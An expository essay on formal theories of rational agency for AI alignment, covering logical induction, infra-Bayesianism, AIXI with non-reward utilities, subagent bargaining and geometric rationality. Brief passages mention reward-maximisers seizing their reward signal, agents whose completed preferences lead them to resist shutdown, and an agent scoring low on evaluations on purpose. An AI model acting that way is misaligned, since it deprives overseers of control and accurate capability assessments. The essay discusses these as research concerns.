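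In the limit, the prices obey all the laws of probability. Theorems cost a dollar, contradictions cost nothing, and a sentence never costs more than any sentence it implies. To that extent, the theory passes the test of recovering the older one. Sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove keep prices strictly between zero and a dollar. One of them is the sentence that arithmetic is free of contradictions, which Gödel showed arithmetic can't prove. An inductor never becomes certain of this sentence, but as $n$ grows, it becomes increasingly confident on day $n$ that no proof of a contradiction fits within, say, $10^n$ characters.

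The more impressive results are about getting theorems right early, since a reasoner could get them right eventually just by waiting for proofs. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input $n$, but nobody can prove this in general, and the program takes longer and longer to run as $n$ grows. We can prove the claim for a particular $n$ by running the program, but this may take far more than $n$ days. For all large enough $n$, an inductor will still give the claim a price close to a dollar by day $n$. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas. After enough of them turn out to be right, Hardy starts believing new ones before he has a proof.

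If there is only a statistical pattern, the inductor learns that pattern. For example, its price for "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents for digits of pi so far out that no efficient method can predict them.

An inductor is also well calibrated if the proportion of true sentences settles down. For example, among infinitely many sentences it prices near 80 cents, that proportion can only settle near 80%. But it may never settle. Suppose sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a different unpredictable digit for each block decides whether its sentences are all true or all false. Then 50 cents is the right price for every sentence, but the proportion that are true will be far from 50% most of the time, because the latest block outweighs all the earlier ones.

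An inductor also retains a weak form of the bound on the extra loss from learning. In the limit of unlimited computation, it gives every sequence of observations at least some fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's mixture gives it. Its log loss therefore exceeds the mixture's by at most a fixed amount, but this is guaranteed only in that limit.

Inductors can reason about themselves as well. Take the sentence "my price on day $n$ will be below 80 cents", where the price in question is the sentence's own. The price approaches 80 cents, and gets so close that no efficient trader can tell which side of 80 it will be on. Inductors also trust what they will think later. Roughly,

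$$P_{\text{now}}\big(\phi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\phi) > p\big) \gtrsim p$$

So if an inductor that currently doubts $\phi$ learned that it would one day be 95% confident of it, it would become about 95% confident at once. (The theorem makes an exception for paradoxical sentences, where the inductor can foresee that its later self will be wrong.) This partly solves Soares and Fallenstein's problem of trusting a more intelligent successor. It avoids the Löbian obstacle because the inductor never has to prove that its later conclusions are true. But the result covers only the inductor's own future beliefs, not what a successor would do with them.

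Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted in a reasoner of this kind. They designed the algorithm around two of these, being computable and being hard to exploit, and proved that ten others follow. No computable reasoner can have all 17.

### The cost in time, and the missing decisions

Most of these results describe what happens eventually, and there is no general way to compute when. Suppose we could compute, for any theorem and any level of confidence, a day by which the inductor would reach that level. Then we could find out whether any sentence is a theorem by checking whether its price reached the level by the computed day. Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no program can decide this for every sentence.

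The algorithm is also too slow to use. It gradually takes every efficient trader into account, and it finds its prices by brute force. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", so logical induction fails the test of providing guarantees for agents that can run.

Part of the trouble is that the criterion is so demanding. A program can compute the $n$-th digit of pi in time polynomial in $n$. Some trader can therefore compute the digit by day $n$, and for large enough $n$ the inductor must be nearly certain of it by then too. A sensible reasoner with other things to do would give each possible digit a probability of 10% until someone needed the answer. Ignoring unimportant traders doesn't fix this, because a trader with a tiny stake still exploits the market if its profits are unlimited. Restricting the market to simple traders might help, but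 nobody has found a principled way to do it.

Logical induction isn't a theory of action either, and adding a simple rule for choosing actions brings back the five-and-ten problem. Suppose an agent takes whichever note has the higher expected value according to the logical inductor's prices. A wealthy trader bets that the agent will get nothing if it takes the ten. This bet lowers the ten's expected value, so the agent takes the five. Since the agent never takes the ten, the bet is never settled and the trader never loses its money. Garrabrant has shown that whether this happens can depend on the order in which the algorithm lists its traders.

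That looks like a defect, but it might also help explain where preferences come from. Someone watching this agent would conclude that it likes fives. Reordering the traders would give an equally rational agent with different preferences. On this view, an action is a belief that comes true because the agent holds it, as when a robot's arm rises whenever the robot is confident that it will. Awkwardly, the agent becomes less uncertain about its own actions as it thinks. If having a choice means being uncertain about what one will do, an agent that had finished thinking would have no choices left.

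### Changing your mind without new evidence

A logical inductor can change its probabilities without observing anything new, because it has had more time to compute. Bayesians traditionally hold that every rational change of belief comes from conditioning on evidence. Demski's *Radical Probabilism* argues against this view, drawing on Richard Jeffrey's later philosophy.

Jeffrey's first objection was that we rarely learn anything with certainty. Someone who sees a cloth in dim light may come away 80% confident that it is red, without being able to name any fact they are sure of that accounts for the 80%. For such cases Jeffrey proposed a rule in which $q$ is the new confidence in $B$:

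$$P_{\text{new}}(A) = q\,P(A \mid B) + (1-q)\,P(A \mid \neg B)$$

If a red cloth is Ann's with probability 0.9 and a cloth of any other colour is hers with probability 0.2, then after the glimpse the probability that the cloth is hers is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. When $q$ is 1, the rule is ordinary conditionalisation.

A practical version handles evidence whose details we can't see. In Demski's example, someone wonders whether people or ancient aliens made an artefact, and starts with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of people. A metallurgist's tests favour people by 4 to 1, while an anthropologist thinks the style favours aliens by 2 to 1. If the two opinions are independent, we can multiply the odds without knowing what either expert saw, which gives 6 to 1 in favour of people.

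Jeffrey's rule still keeps $P(A \mid B)$ fixed, and Jeffrey was willing to give that up as well. The standard argument that a bookie can take money from anyone who doesn't update by conditioning depends on the bookie knowing how the agent will change its mind. It shows only that an agent that can predict its own updates should follow a fixed rule. It doesn't apply to a chess player, who can't predict what she will think of a move after studying it for ten minutes.

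Your current belief still has to equal the average of what you expect to believe later, just as it does for a Bayesian. Otherwise a bookie can exploit you. Suppose your price for a share is 50 cents today, and you expect it to be 60 cents tomorrow on average. A bookie buys the share from you for 50 cents and sells you, for 60 cents, a contract that pays whatever tomorrow's price turns out to be. Tomorrow the bookie sells you back the share at that price and uses the money to pay what the contract owes. The bookie gains 10 cents whatever happens.

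Demski considers convergence an improvement on Bayes, since a Bayesian's beliefs are guaranteed to converge only if the hypotheses are good enough. Adding hypotheses fixes some failures but leaves others. For example, a Bayesian who initially considers every possible bias of a coin equally likely can handle a fair coin. But suppose the coin lands heads 5 times, then tails 25 times, then heads 125 times, with each run five times longer than the last. The Bayesian will swing forever between near certainty that the coin favours heads and near certainty that it favours tails.

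A Bayesian can reply that the agent always observes something for certain. A robot may be unsure what its camera saw, but it knows what signal the camera sent and could condition on that. But the robot then needs hypotheses about its camera, its wiring and its own mistakes, and one of those hypotheses has to be right. Jeffrey's philosophy, by contrast, permits almost any update and doesn't explain where a good one would come from. Logical induction gives one detailed answer, in which updates come from competition among traders.

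### A set of probabilities and a worst case

Infra-Bayesianism starts from the problem that an agent's world is bigger than the agent. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* adds that, according to results in learning theory, an agent cannot even treat every environment as possible. In AXRP's *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy explained that the theory borrows from imprecise probability, which had mostly interested decision theorists and economists. The agent has a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, and chooses the act with the highest worst-case expected utility over that set.

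Suppose an agent must choose between 0.4 for certain and a ticket that pays 1 if some event happens. It knows only that the event's probability is between 0.3 and 0.7. If it judges options by their worst-case expected value, the ticket is worth 0.3, so it takes the 0.4. A Bayesian that spreads its belief evenly over the range values the ticket at 0.5 and takes the ticket.

A Bayesian who thought the event had a probability of 0.35 would make the same choice. But the agent also prefers a sure 0.4 to a second ticket, which pays 1 if the event does *not* happen, because the probability of that is also between 0.3 and 0.7. No single probability explains both choices, because the event would have to be both less than 40% likely and more than 60% likely. An observer who assumed the agent had a single prior would therefore misread its beliefs.

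If a fair coin decides which of the two tickets the agent gets, the agent wins exactly half the time, whatever the probability of the event. It values this gamble at 0.5 and prefers it to the sure 0.4, though it prefers the sure 0.4 to either ticket alone. These preferences violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom.

It can also leave the agent worse off. If the agent faces the two choices one after the other and doesn't expect the second, it ends up with 0.8, when the two tickets together would have paid 1 for certain. An agent that knows about both offers in advance takes both tickets. Planning ahead prevents the loss, as it did for the holidaymaker with incomplete preferences.

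### Why updating needs care

An agent with a credal set goes wrong if it learns in the obvious way, by applying Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set. Suppose the agent holds a ticket that pays 1 if a fair coin lands heads. The ticket is worth 0.5, so the agent rightly refuses to swap it for 0.4. Then someone tells it for free whether the coin "matches" the uncertain event. The coin matches if it landed heads and the event happened, or if it landed tails and the event didn't happen.

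Suppose the event has probability $p$ and is independent of the coin. Given a match, the probability of heads is $p$, and given no match it is $1-p$. Since $p$ can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the lowest possible probability of heads is 0.3 after either answer, so the agent gives up the ticket and takes 0.4. It would have paid not to hear the answer, contrary to Good's theorem that free information never hurts on average.

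In infra-Bayesianism, the agent also keeps track of how likely each distribution made the answer it heard, and how much its plan would have earned if it had heard the other answer. If it keeps the ticket after either answer, its expected utility is $0.5p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5$. If it plans to keep the ticket after "no match" but swap after "match", its expected utility is $0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5(1-p)$, which can be as low as 0.35, so it keeps the ticket. With this rule, a free observation can't lower the worst-case value of the agent's best plan, because the agent can plan to ignore the observation.

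The agent does what it would have committed to before it heard anything. Under updateless decision theory, Alice does the same when she keeps her card hidden, and the *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents infra-Bayesianism as a natural way to implement that theory. But the agent has to know what it would have done, and earned, in situations that didn't arise.

### Guarantees from incomplete hypotheses

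With credal sets, a hypothesis no longer has to describe the whole world. Suppose an agent travels to work each day by bus or train. The traffic depends on thousands of other people, so no model that fits in the agent's memory predicts it correctly. But the agent can consider the hypothesis that the train has at least an 80% chance of being on time each day, whatever happened before. This hypothesis is the credal set of all processes, however complicated, that meet that condition. Another hypothesis might be the same for the bus, with 90% in place of 80%.

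An agent can start with many hypotheses like these and learn which ones to rely on. If the one about the train is true, and the agent can learn in that environment, it will eventually be on time at least about 80% of the time, without ever needing a correct theory of the traffic. Realizability then requires only that one of the sets contain the truth.

A credal set would also have protected the learner that was misled by tosses of a fair coin into accepting a bet that pays 10 on heads and costs 15 on tails. An agent whose credal set contains every probability of heads from 0.3 to 0.7 values the bet at −7.5, its expected value when that probability is 0.3. If the agent keeps the same credal set however the tosses go, it will always refuse the bet.

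In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) work out how fast an agent can learn this way. They measure regret against the best worst-case value that the true hypothesis allows. For the commuter who has only the hypothesis about the train, the target is 80%, even if a perfectly informed traveller would be on time every day.

In this method, the agent estimates its environment on each round and then chooses an action at random from a weighted mix. The bound on its regret depends on how good the estimates are and on the decision-estimation coefficient. This coefficient is roughly how much regret the agent can still suffer, using the best mix of actions, when its estimate is only slightly wrong.

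Small errors can matter. Suppose a safe has a million possible combinations and only one opens it. An agent that predicts "the safe stays shut" for every combination is wrong about only one, so its estimate is nearly perfect, but it misses out on everything in the safe. The coefficient stays large until the agent's error is small enough to reveal the combination that works. With infinitely many combinations, the coefficient would never shrink and the agent would never learn.

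Appel and Kosoy prove that the agent can learn, in the sense that its average regret goes to zero, if two conditions hold. The coefficient must shrink at least as fast as some positive power of the size of the error, and the estimator's total error must grow more slowly than the number of rounds. They also prove lower bounds on regret. These don't match the upper bounds exactly, but together the bounds determine which problems an agent can learn at a power-law rate.

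This gets much closer than logical induction to the guarantees Kosoy wants, because the bounds apply after a finite amount of experience. But they don't limit the computation, so the agent might still take far too long to choose each action. Infra-Bayesianism easily passes the test of recovering expected utility theory, because when every credal set contains just one distribution, the worst-case expected utility is the expected utility under that distribution.

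### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Planning for the worst can lead to absurd behaviour. Suppose a meteor may be about to hit the Earth. Working is worth 10 if it misses and 0 if it hits, while saying tearful goodbyes is worth 2 either way. If one credal set contains both possibilities and the agent has no idea how likely each is, the worst case for working is 0, so the agent says goodbye to everyone today and again tomorrow.

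The reply is that the agent should treat the meteor as a separate hypothesis with its own prior probability. If that probability is 1%, working is worth 9.9 and saying goodbye is worth 2, so the agent goes to work. A hypothesis under which the agent's actions make no difference does not affect the decision, because it adds the same amount to the value of every option. An infra-Bayesian agent therefore concentrates on the hypotheses under which its actions matter.

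That answers the example, but the results now depend heavily on which environments go into the credal sets and on the prior over those sets. The theory doesn't settle either choice, just as Bayesianism doesn't settle where priors come from. A larger set is more likely to contain the true environment, but it gives a weaker guarantee. The set of all possible environments certainly contains the true one, but it guarantees nothing better than the worst possible outcome.

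Credal sets don't remove the problem of irreversible mistakes either. Kosoy has given the absence of such traps as a sufficient condition for learning.

It is also unclear whether any real AI system will resemble these agents. Kosoy regards infra-Bayesianism as an ideal that real systems can at best approximate, and guesses that studying the ideal will still help us understand them. A sceptic can answer that the first AI systems capable of threatening the world may not be coherent enough for the comparison to help. Nobody has yet tested Kosoy's guess by using infra-Bayesianism to predict what an existing system will do.

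### AIXI with other goals

Credal sets also appear in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025), though its aim was to give AIXI goals other than collecting reward. Reward-maximisers have a reason to seize control of their reward signal, so developers might prefer to specify the utility function themselves. Wyeth and Hutter let it be almost any function of the agent's whole history of actions and observations.

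They do require the function to be continuous, which here means that events in the very distant future make very little difference. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent that doesn't discount future rewards gets $1 - 1/t$ for first pressing a button at time $t$. It should press the button at some point, but it would always do better to wait one more turn.

A second problem is that some of the programs in AIXI's mixture of hypotheses stop producing output partway through, and no algorithm can exclude them all. The probabilities they assign then don't add up to 1. Suppose one such program predicts a green light with probability 0.4 and a red light with probability 0.4, leaving 0.2 unassigned. If green has a utility of 1 and red has a utility of 0.5, the expected utility depends on how the unassigned 0.2 is treated.

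| What the missing 0.2 means | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| The agent dies, with utility 0 | 0.60 |
| We don't know which light it will be, so assume the worse | 0.70 |
| Nothing, so scale up the other probabilities | 0.75 |

The missing probability is usually interpreted as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter propose that it can be interpreted just as naturally as ignorance. The hypothesis then represents a credal set containing every way of distributing the missing probability, and they calculate its value with the Choquet integral, which in this setting equals the worst case over the set.

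They prove that if rewards are never negative and can be zero, this worst-case value equals AIXI's ordinary value. The worst outcome for such an agent is to get no more reward, which is equivalent to dying. So in the original setting, AIXI already acted like a worst-case reasoner with a credal set.

For other rewards, the two readings can lead to different choices. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, the agent chooses between action 1, for a reward of 1, and action 2, for a reward of 2, but each use of action 2 has a 50% chance of ending the interaction. The weight on rewards halves every turn. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1. If the end of the interaction means death, always choosing action 2 is worth only 2/3, so the agent chooses action 1. If it means ignorance, the agent assumes it will get the lowest possible reward, which is 1, every turn from then on. Always choosing action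 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent chooses action 2.

The ignorance reading has a computational advantage. If a program can approximate the utility function from below, with estimates that never fall, then a program can approximate the value of the best policy in the same way. This isn't true in general under the death reading. However, the advantage doesn't bring AIXI much closer to something we could run, and ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. Wyeth and Hutter suggest looking instead for a principled way to redistribute the missing probability.

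## Theories that relax the demands on goals

Wyeth and Hutter let AIXI have almost any utility function, but their agent still has a single one, which ranks every possible history and never changes. Few people or organisations seem to have such a function, so several researchers have looked for theories that demand less of an agent's goals, often by giving the agent several utility functions and a rule for combining them.

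### Committees with a veto

Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) concerns agents whose preferences have gaps, like the holidaymaker who prefers neither the mountains nor the sea. He models such an agent as a committee. Each member has an ordinary utility function, and the committee swaps one thing for another only if some member gains and nobody loses. For example, suppose John and David share a pizza and have these utilities:

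| | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

The only swap they both accept is mushroom for pepperoni. John vetoes every swap to anchovy, and David vetoes every swap away from it, so if they start with anchovy, they keep it.

Nobody can run a money pump on this committee. Every swap it accepts increases the sum of the two utilities, so a series of swaps can't end where it began. But its refusal to swap to or from anchovy is a preferential gap rather than indifference, so no utility function over toppings describes its choices.

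Wentworth argues that a committee like this can represent any preferences over finitely many options, as long as they contain no cycles. We can picture each option as a point, with one axis for each member's utility. The committee moves from one point to another only if no coordinate goes down. The smallest number of axes needed to represent the preferences is called their order dimension. It is two in the pizza example. When it is one, the committee is an ordinary utility maximiser.

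Wentworth's main real-world example is a financial market, where a trade happens only if no trader involved objects. What the market does next depends on which traders are rich, and that depends on what happened earlier, as it did for the two farmers who bid over shared land. The traders never vote to redistribute their wealth, so the market has no preference between one distribution and another. Economists say that such a market has no representative agent. Wentworth also suspects that people are more like committees than single maximisers, since what we want often depends on how we got where we are.

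This model loses some predictive power. We need to know the agent's history as well as its preferences, and the veto rule doesn't always pick an option. If John and David have no pizza and someone offers them mushroom or anchovy, both would prefer either pizza to none, so the rule doesn't determine which they take. The theory also covers only choices whose outcomes are certain. Wentworth conjectured that committees of Bayesian utility maximisers would play the same role under uncertainty, but he called this a wide-open problem.

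### Bargaining away the gaps

Four years later, in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argued that the original post was wrong. Soares had convinced Wentworth that the members of a committee could do better by signing a contract.

Suppose that half the time John and David have mushroom and someone offers them anchovy, and the other half they have anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. They turn down both offers because John vetoes the first swap and David vetoes the second. Before any offers arrive, they could agree that John will give up his veto if David gives up his.

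| | Pizza they end up with | John's expected utility | David's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | half mushroom, half anchovy | 1.5 | 2 |
| Contract | half anchovy, half pepperoni | 2 | 2.5 |

They have anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni has replaced mushroom. The committee now also has a complete ranking, with pepperoni first and mushroom last.

The contract needs adjusting if one offer is more common than the other. Suppose they start with anchovy three-quarters of the time. If David always gave up his veto, his expected utility would fall from 2.5 to 2.25. He can instead agree to give it up with a probability of one third, decided by a random draw when they sign. They then still have anchovy three-quarters of the time and pepperoni the rest of the time, and each of them gains 0.25.

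According to Wentworth and Lorell, a contract like this is available whenever an agent prefers B to A and has no preference between C and either of them. If no three options are related in this way, a utility function already fits the agent's preferences. So an agent that takes every available gain will end up maximising utility. They also challenge economists by arguing that if real markets have no representative agent, someone should be able to get rich by arranging the missing contracts.

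They present this as an intuitive argument that still needs a rigorous version, and they list several weaknesses. John and David don't think ahead when they trade but do when they sign the contract. They have to agree about which offers are likely, and the negotiations can break down. The argument also assumes that an agent with no preference keeps what it has. A single agent with the same gaps in its preferences would have no preference against either swap, so it could accept both without a contract and get the better mix of pizzas while its preferences stayed incomplete.

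The dispute matters for safety because Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to build agents that don't resist being shut down. If agents tend to complete their preferences, they might eventually start to resist.

### Multiplying utilities

A committee that bargains its way to a complete ranking still has to decide how much each member counts. Harsanyi's theorem leads to a weighted sum of their utilities. Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality*, recommends a family of methods that multiply instead. His *Geometric rationality is not VNM rational* gives a formal definition. The agent has several utility functions $u_i$, none of them ever negative, with weights $p_i$ that add up to 1. It ranks each lottery $L$ by

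$$G(L) = \prod_i \big(\mathbb{E}_L[u_i]\big)^{p_i}$$

This is a weighted geometric mean of the expected utilities. Maximising it is equivalent to maximising the weighted average of their logarithms. With only one utility function, it is expected utility.

Ann and Ben's day out shows the difference.

| | Ann | Ben | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hills | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Museum | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
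| Coin toss between sea and hills | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The group prefers the museum to both the sea and the hills, but prefers a coin toss between the sea and the hills to the museum. This violates the independence axiom, because an expected-utility maximiser can never prefer a lottery to every one of its prizes.

Garrabrant accepts this and defends it with the example of a married couple who are deciding where to live. With some invented utilities, it works like this:

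| | Wife | Husband |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 4 | 1 |
| Boston | 2 | 3 |
| California | 2 | 10 |

If they can only choose between Atlanta and Boston, they choose Boston, because 2 × 3 is more than 4 × 1. Suppose the husband also has an 80% chance of a job in California, and they will move there if he gets it. If they plan to move to Atlanta if he doesn't, the wife's expected utility is 2.4 and the husband's is 8.2, and the product is 19.7. If they plan on Boston instead, the product is 2 × 8.6 = 17.2. The husband already does so well on average that it seems fair to let the wife choose the city if he doesn't get the job.

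If he doesn't get the job, a bookie might offer to let them switch to Boston for a penny, expecting them to pay because they would normally prefer it. They refuse and go to Atlanta as planned. The drawback is that they must keep caring about a future that is no longer possible. Garrabrant thinks that even a couple who had never discussed what to do without the job should work out what they would have agreed and stick to it. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) also argues that an agent can drop independence without becoming exploitable. Someone who accepts the axiom could reply that the couple have a fair way to settle disagreements, but that we shouldn't call its results preferences.

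### One bet

The logarithm also appears in a rule for gambling that John Kelly published in 1956. Suppose someone with 100 dollars can bet any amount at even odds on a coin, and believes it has a 60% chance of landing heads. Each dollar bet on heads gains 20 cents on average, so to maximise expected money they should bet all 100 dollars. They would have 120 dollars on average, and nothing at all 40% of the time. A Kelly bettor maximises the expected logarithm of their money instead. If they bet $f$ dollars, that is

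$$0.6\,\log(100+f) + 0.4\,\log(100-f)$$

which is highest when $f$ is 20.

Garrabrant explains this as a fair settlement between two possible future selves. The one who will see heads has a 60% chance of existing, so it controls 60 dollars and bets them on heads. The other controls 40 dollars and bets them on tails. The bets cancel except for 20 dollars on heads.

Someone whose utility was the logarithm of their money would also bet 20 dollars, so the bet alone is consistent with expected utility theory. The agent departs from the theory when it takes the logarithm of an average, as Ann and Ben's group does with the coin toss.

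Two Kelly bettors can also be treated as a single Kelly bettor. Suppose a second bettor has 100 dollars and thinks the chance of tails is 90%. They bet 80 dollars on tails, so the two bettors together have a net bet of 60 dollars on tails. A single bettor with 200 dollars who considered both opinions equally likely to be right would put the chance of tails at 65% and would also bet 60 dollars on it. If the coin lands heads, the first bettor has 120 dollars and the second has 20. This ratio of 6 to 1 equals the odds that a Bayesian who initially considered the two opinions equally likely would now give in favor of the first.

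This doesn't hold for bargaining in general. The usual multiplying rule, John Nash's, picks the deal that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks, which are what each would get without a deal. *Unpacking geometric rationality* shows that when two groups bargain this way, the result can differ from what their members would agree to if they all bargained as individuals. Suppose three people can share 12 dollars if they all cooperate and would each get nothing alone. Bargaining as individuals, they get 4 dollars each. Now suppose two of them form a group that could make 2 dollars for each of its members without the third. If the group's score is the product of its members' shares, its fallback is 4, and the agreement gives its members about 4.31 dollars each and the third person 3.38. That may be reasonable, since the pair has a better fallback, but it means the result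 depends on where we draw the boundaries between agents.

Multiplying utilities also requires a meaningful zero. Adding 1 to all of Ann's utilities doesn't change her preferences, but it changes the group's choice from the coin toss to the hills, which Ann likes least. Nash's fallbacks supply a zero when people negotiate, but it is less clear what would supply one for the competing desires of a single mind. Garrabrant warns against multiplying too much, because an agent that treats each of its small wants as a party that deserves fairness may divide its actions among them and never maximise anything.

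### Goals as predictions

In active inference, a target distribution over observations takes the place of the utility function. Levine's translation from one to the other also works in reverse, so if $p^*$ is the target,

$$u(o) = \log p^*(o), \qquad p^*(o) = \frac{e^{u(o)}}{\sum_{o'} e^{u(o')}}$$

For example, suppose the target gives a probability of 0.6 to a very comfortable stroll, 0.3 to a comfortable one and 0.1 to a miserable wet one. The utilities are then −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. On the earlier scale from 0 to 10, the comfortable stroll is worth 6.1. An agent with these utilities takes its umbrella once the chance of rain exceeds 39%, compared with 30% for the agent that valued the comfortable stroll at 7.

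*An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence* (2010) offers a reason for using the logarithm. It assumes that more desirable events are more probable, and that the utility of two events together is the sum of their separate utilities. Probabilities multiply, and the logarithm turns multiplication into addition.

Doubling all three utilities leaves an expected-utility maximiser's decisions unchanged but changes the target distribution to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. This matters because, in the standard version of active inference, an agent ranks plans by the expected value of $\log p^*$ plus the amount it expects to learn about the hidden state of the world. When no plan would teach it anything, it is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. Otherwise it may give up some utility for information it can't use. Learning the result of a fair coin toss provides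 $\log 2$, or 0.69, units of information, which is exactly the difference in $\log p^*$ between the very comfortable stroll and the comfortable one under the original utilities. If the target concerns only the stroll, the agent would be equally happy with the very comfortable stroll or with the comfortable one plus the result of an irrelevant coin toss. With the doubled utilities, it would prefer the very comfortable stroll.

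Fernando Rosas relates utilities to probabilities in a different way in *Utilities as Legendre duals of probabilities* (2026). He starts with what an agent can do instead of what it wants. Following Roy Fox, he describes an agent's abilities by its capability space $C$, the set of all probability distributions over histories that it could bring about by choosing one policy or another. For any function $u$ that gives each history $x$ a number, we can ask how high an average the agent could achieve:

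$$\sigma(u) = \max_{p \in C} \sum_x p(x)\,u(x)$$

If the agent can mix its policies and $C$ includes its own boundary, then the values of $\sigma(u)$ for every $u$ determine $C$ exactly. The reconstruction uses the Legendre–Fenchel transform, which describes a convex shape by the flat surfaces that touch it. Suppose a robot can leave a lamp on with any probability from 0.2 to 0.9. Its best score is 0.9 when we reward it for the lamp being on and 0.8 when we reward it for the lamp being off. Those two scores determine the whole range.

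Here a utility function is only a test we could give the agent, and the robot might never want the lamp on. So this is not a theory of goals, though it could still be useful for safety. We could express an agent's inability to cause some disaster in terms of the shape of its capability space, and each evaluation would rule out some of the shapes that space could have. Evaluations can do this only if the agent tries its best. If the robot scored 0.5 on purpose, we would wrongly conclude that it couldn't do better.

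### Webs of beliefs

Ngo's *Agents as webs of beliefs* (2026) keeps the idea that goals are a kind of prediction, but tries to fix two problems with that idea. Ngo treats actions as self-fulfilling beliefs, like the belief that raises the robot's arm.

A runner might think she has a 36% chance of winning next month's race if she trains and a 4% chance if she doesn't. She gives herself a 25% chance of training, so she puts her overall chance of winning at 12%. We could give her the goal of winning by fixing that estimate at 28%. Her beliefs are then consistent if she is 75% confident that she will train. That belief is self-fulfilling, so she becomes more likely to train.

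But if she wants to win, she should simply train. The 75% figure also depends on the arbitrary number we fixed. If we had fixed her chance of winning at 50%, no amount of training would have made her beliefs consistent unless she exaggerated how much training helps.

Ngo suggests that a goal should push on a belief without fixing it. He calls these pushes "drives" and uses "anchors" for the evidence that holds other beliefs in place. A drive raises the runner's belief that she will win. Because of the evidence, her two conditional beliefs barely change, but nothing anchors her belief about whether she will train, so it can rise almost to 100%. If the drives are very weak compared with the evidence, her picture of the world stays accurate and she still trains. Ngo thinks we might be able to define a utility function for an agent in this limit, which would recover the older theory.

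Away from the limit, beliefs and goals are not fully separate, and stronger drives produce more wishful thinking. This may describe people quite well. It also helps explain procrastination, because someone can believe training is a good idea without believing they will do it.

Ngo's proposal is still a sketch. He hasn't formally defined a belief web, and he doesn't know whether such a web would reach the best set of self-fulfilling beliefs or get stuck in a worse set nearby. He also wants to require each belief to be consistent only with its neighbours, but there is no finished theory of how to do that when agents keep forming new concepts.

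### Coalitions inside an agent

In March 2025 Ngo proposed what he calls coalitional agency. He thinks active inference lacks an account of how goals inside the same agent compete. In his proposal, an agent consists of subagents that bargain with each other and are themselves made up of smaller subagents.

He argues that Harsanyi's weighted sum is a poor way to combine them. Suppose two people each want as much cake as possible and value every slice equally. If the weights differ, one of them gets all the cake. If the weights are equal, the group doesn't care who gets it, and the slightest incentive could tip it either way. One commenter replied that real maximisers wouldn't mind one person getting everything. Suppose a budget could buy 12 slices for one person or 10 for the other, and each is equally likely to be the cheaper one to feed. Splitting the budget equally gives each an average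 of 5.5 slices, while spending it all on the cheaper one gives each an average of 6. Ngo agreed, but pointed out that both would have a reason to lie about their costs, and that whoever learned they would get no cake would have a reason to back out.

So he wants subagents to agree on a procedure in which each does best by being honest, as when one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. For beliefs, he suggests a prediction market like the one in logical induction. For plans, he suggests an auction in which subagents bid for control and receive the reward that results, so none of them gains by bidding more than it expects to earn. For values, he suggests drawing one subagent's vote at random. If Ann voted for the sea and Ben for the hills, each would expect 0.5. If they both valued the museum at 0.6 instead of 0.4, they would do better by agreeing to vote for it.

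A theorem by Andrew Critch gives some support to the idea of a market. *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!* interprets it as showing that the members of a coalition should bet their influence on their disagreements. Suppose two members have equal influence, and one thinks the chance of rain is 80% while the other thinks it is 20%. They could agree that the first will have 80% of the influence if it rains and the second will have 80% if it doesn't. Each then thinks it will probably have most of the influence. Influence moves towards members who predict well, so no fixed weighted sum describes the coalition.

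Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, also wants a theory of agents made of agents. In its founding announcement, the group calls most of game theory "horizontal" because it describes agents at the same level, such as two companies. The group wants a "vertical" theory that describes, for example, how a company relates to its employees. Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* (2024) calls the lack of good mathematics for this a critical gap in AI alignment.

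Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, supply some of that mathematics. Each subagent is a probability distribution $P_i$ over a finite set of outcomes, and its utility for an outcome is the logarithm of its probability, as in active inference. They chose the logarithm partly because developers usually train language models to maximise the log probability of text. The subagents combine into

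$$P(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

where the weights $\beta_i$ add up to 1 and $Z$ makes the probabilities do the same. This is Harsanyi's weighted sum applied to logarithms. A subagent benefits from joining if its expected utility is higher under $P$ than under its own distribution.

For example, suppose one part of a person wants to sleep with probability 0.9, eat with probability 0.09 and play with probability 0.01. Another part wants the same, but with the probabilities for eating and playing swapped. With equal weights, the combined agent sleeps about 94% of the time, eats about 3% and plays about 3%. The expected utility of each part rises from −0.36 to −0.32, because the extra sleep, which both want most, outweighs getting less of its second choice.

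Lee and colleagues prove that this can't happen when there are only two outcomes. Suppose the two parts could only sleep or eat, and one gives sleep a higher probability than the other. The combined probability lies in between. The part that gives sleep the lower probability benefits from the increase only if it already favours sleep, and the other benefits from the decrease only if it favours eating. Both conditions can't hold, because if the first part favours sleep, the other favours it even more. Lee and colleagues also show that simply averaging the probabilities never benefits every part, however many outcomes there are.

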